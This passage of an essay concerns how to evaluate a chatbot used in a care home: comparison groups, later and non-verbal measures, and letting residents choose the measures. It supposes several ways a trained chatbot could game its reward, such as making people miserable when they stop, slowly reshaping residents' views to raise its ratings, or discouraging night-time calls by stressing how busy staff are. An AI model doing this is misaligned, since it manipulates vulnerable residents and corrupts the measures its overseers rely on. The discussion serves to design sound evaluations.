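Researchers have studied how social media affects people's lives by paying them to stop using it. Before the 2018 US elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, while a comparison group kept theirs. Those who stopped gained about an hour a day and spent more time with friends and family, but knew less about the news. Their well-being improved by a small amount, 0.09 standard deviations. Afterwards, they used Facebook less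 than the comparison group and put a lower price on it.

That last result suggests that what people would pay to keep a product partly reflects never having been without it. A much larger study of Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election, published in 2025, found even smaller emotional benefits from stopping, about 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. In both studies, people reported their own feelings and knew whether they had stopped. The 2018 study also left out anyone who wanted more than $102 to stop, which probably excluded many of the most attached users.

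Some chatbot trials, including the Therabot trial and a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, had a group without a chatbot. Those trials can show what happens when people start using a chatbot. To learn what a year of nightly use has done, researchers would need to pay established users to stop, then follow them for months.

A developer can get a flattering result by choosing a weak comparison. Residents may do better with the chatbot than with an evening of television, but the home replaced visitors with the chatbot, so visitors are the right comparison. Residents with and without the chatbot also affect each other. If those who have it stop coming to the lounge, their neighbours lose company too. Both groups could become lonelier with no difference between them. Comparing homes that use the chatbot with homes that don't would avoid this problem.

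Training a chatbot to maximise the difference in happiness between users and people who have stopped using it would be worse, because making people miserable when they stop would widen the gap just as making users happier would. A study should therefore include people who never had the chatbot and last long enough for the distress of stopping to pass.

### Later measures, and measures without words

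Waiting to measure approval helps because some kinds of approval fade. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more attention today but makes people trust a site less later. A system trained only on today's clicks will use clickbait, while one trained over a longer period can learn to avoid it. But a longer period also makes slower kinds of influence worthwhile, such as spending months changing someone so that they become easier to please. If residents always gave their ratings in December, training could favour a chatbot that had changed their views by then in ways that raised its ratings.

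Later ratings can also be higher because unhappy people have left. Residents who moved out in the spring will not answer in December, so the home should count everyone who was there at the start and find out why some left. Waiting also leaves less time to use the results. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 15 months, so a one-year study of its first users would have finished only shortly before OpenAI replaced it.

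Measures that do not depend on words avoid some of these problems. The home could record sleep, weight, falls, night-time calls, and how often residents phone a friend or sit with somebody at dinner. But once a reward depends on a measure, there is usually an easy way to improve the measure without making residents better off. Pills lengthen sleep, sweet puddings add weight, and keeping people in their chairs prevents falls. A chatbot could reduce night-time calls by telling residents how busy the staff are.

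It helps to combine measures so that a trick that improves one makes another worse. For example, sleeping pills make old people more likely to fall, and residents who stay in their chairs see less of their friends. The home should also keep at least one measure out of training and use it only as a check. Even that measure becomes less reliable if the developer tests 20 versions of the chatbot and always releases the one that scores best on it, because the check then acts as another reward, though a slower one.

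### Who chooses the measures?

All these safeguards depend on somebody deciding what to measure, and the people affected may know of harms that nobody else would think to record. *Towards Experience-Centered AI*, by Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, argues that developers should draw on people's lived experience, alongside technical measurements, throughout the design and evaluation of an AI system. It counts as users both a care provider who works with a chatbot and a patient who talks to it. Different users may want different measures. For example, night staff may care how often the bell rings, while a resident may care whether anyone asked her opinion that day.

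Former visitors do not use the chatbot at all, but they may have noticed things about the residents that no longer reach anybody.

People may also want to record that they chose not to use a system. In workshops run by Arzberger and colleagues, some participants saw choosing not to engage with an AI system as a way of responding to its failures, and some ideas went beyond the individual user towards collective responsibility. A rating form cannot capture non-use, because someone who has stopped talking to the chatbot has no conversation to rate. The home could count the residents who stopped using the chatbot and ask them why.

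Resident participation is a safeguard that a developer can game, for example by inviting only residents who like the chatbot or by having them choose from a list the developer wrote. Asking too late is a problem even for an honest developer. After a year of conversations about independence, residents may propose measuring how rarely they need help. Even if every resident voted freely, that measure would presuppose the value being tested.

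Ideally, the home would ask residents before the chatbot arrives what a good evening is like and what would make them want their visitors to come back. Later, it could ask new residents the same questions before they have used the chatbot. The home should let people add measures as they discover new problems, but drop one only if those who never took to the chatbot agree. Otherwise, the residents whom the chatbot has influenced most could vote to drop the measure that shows its influence.
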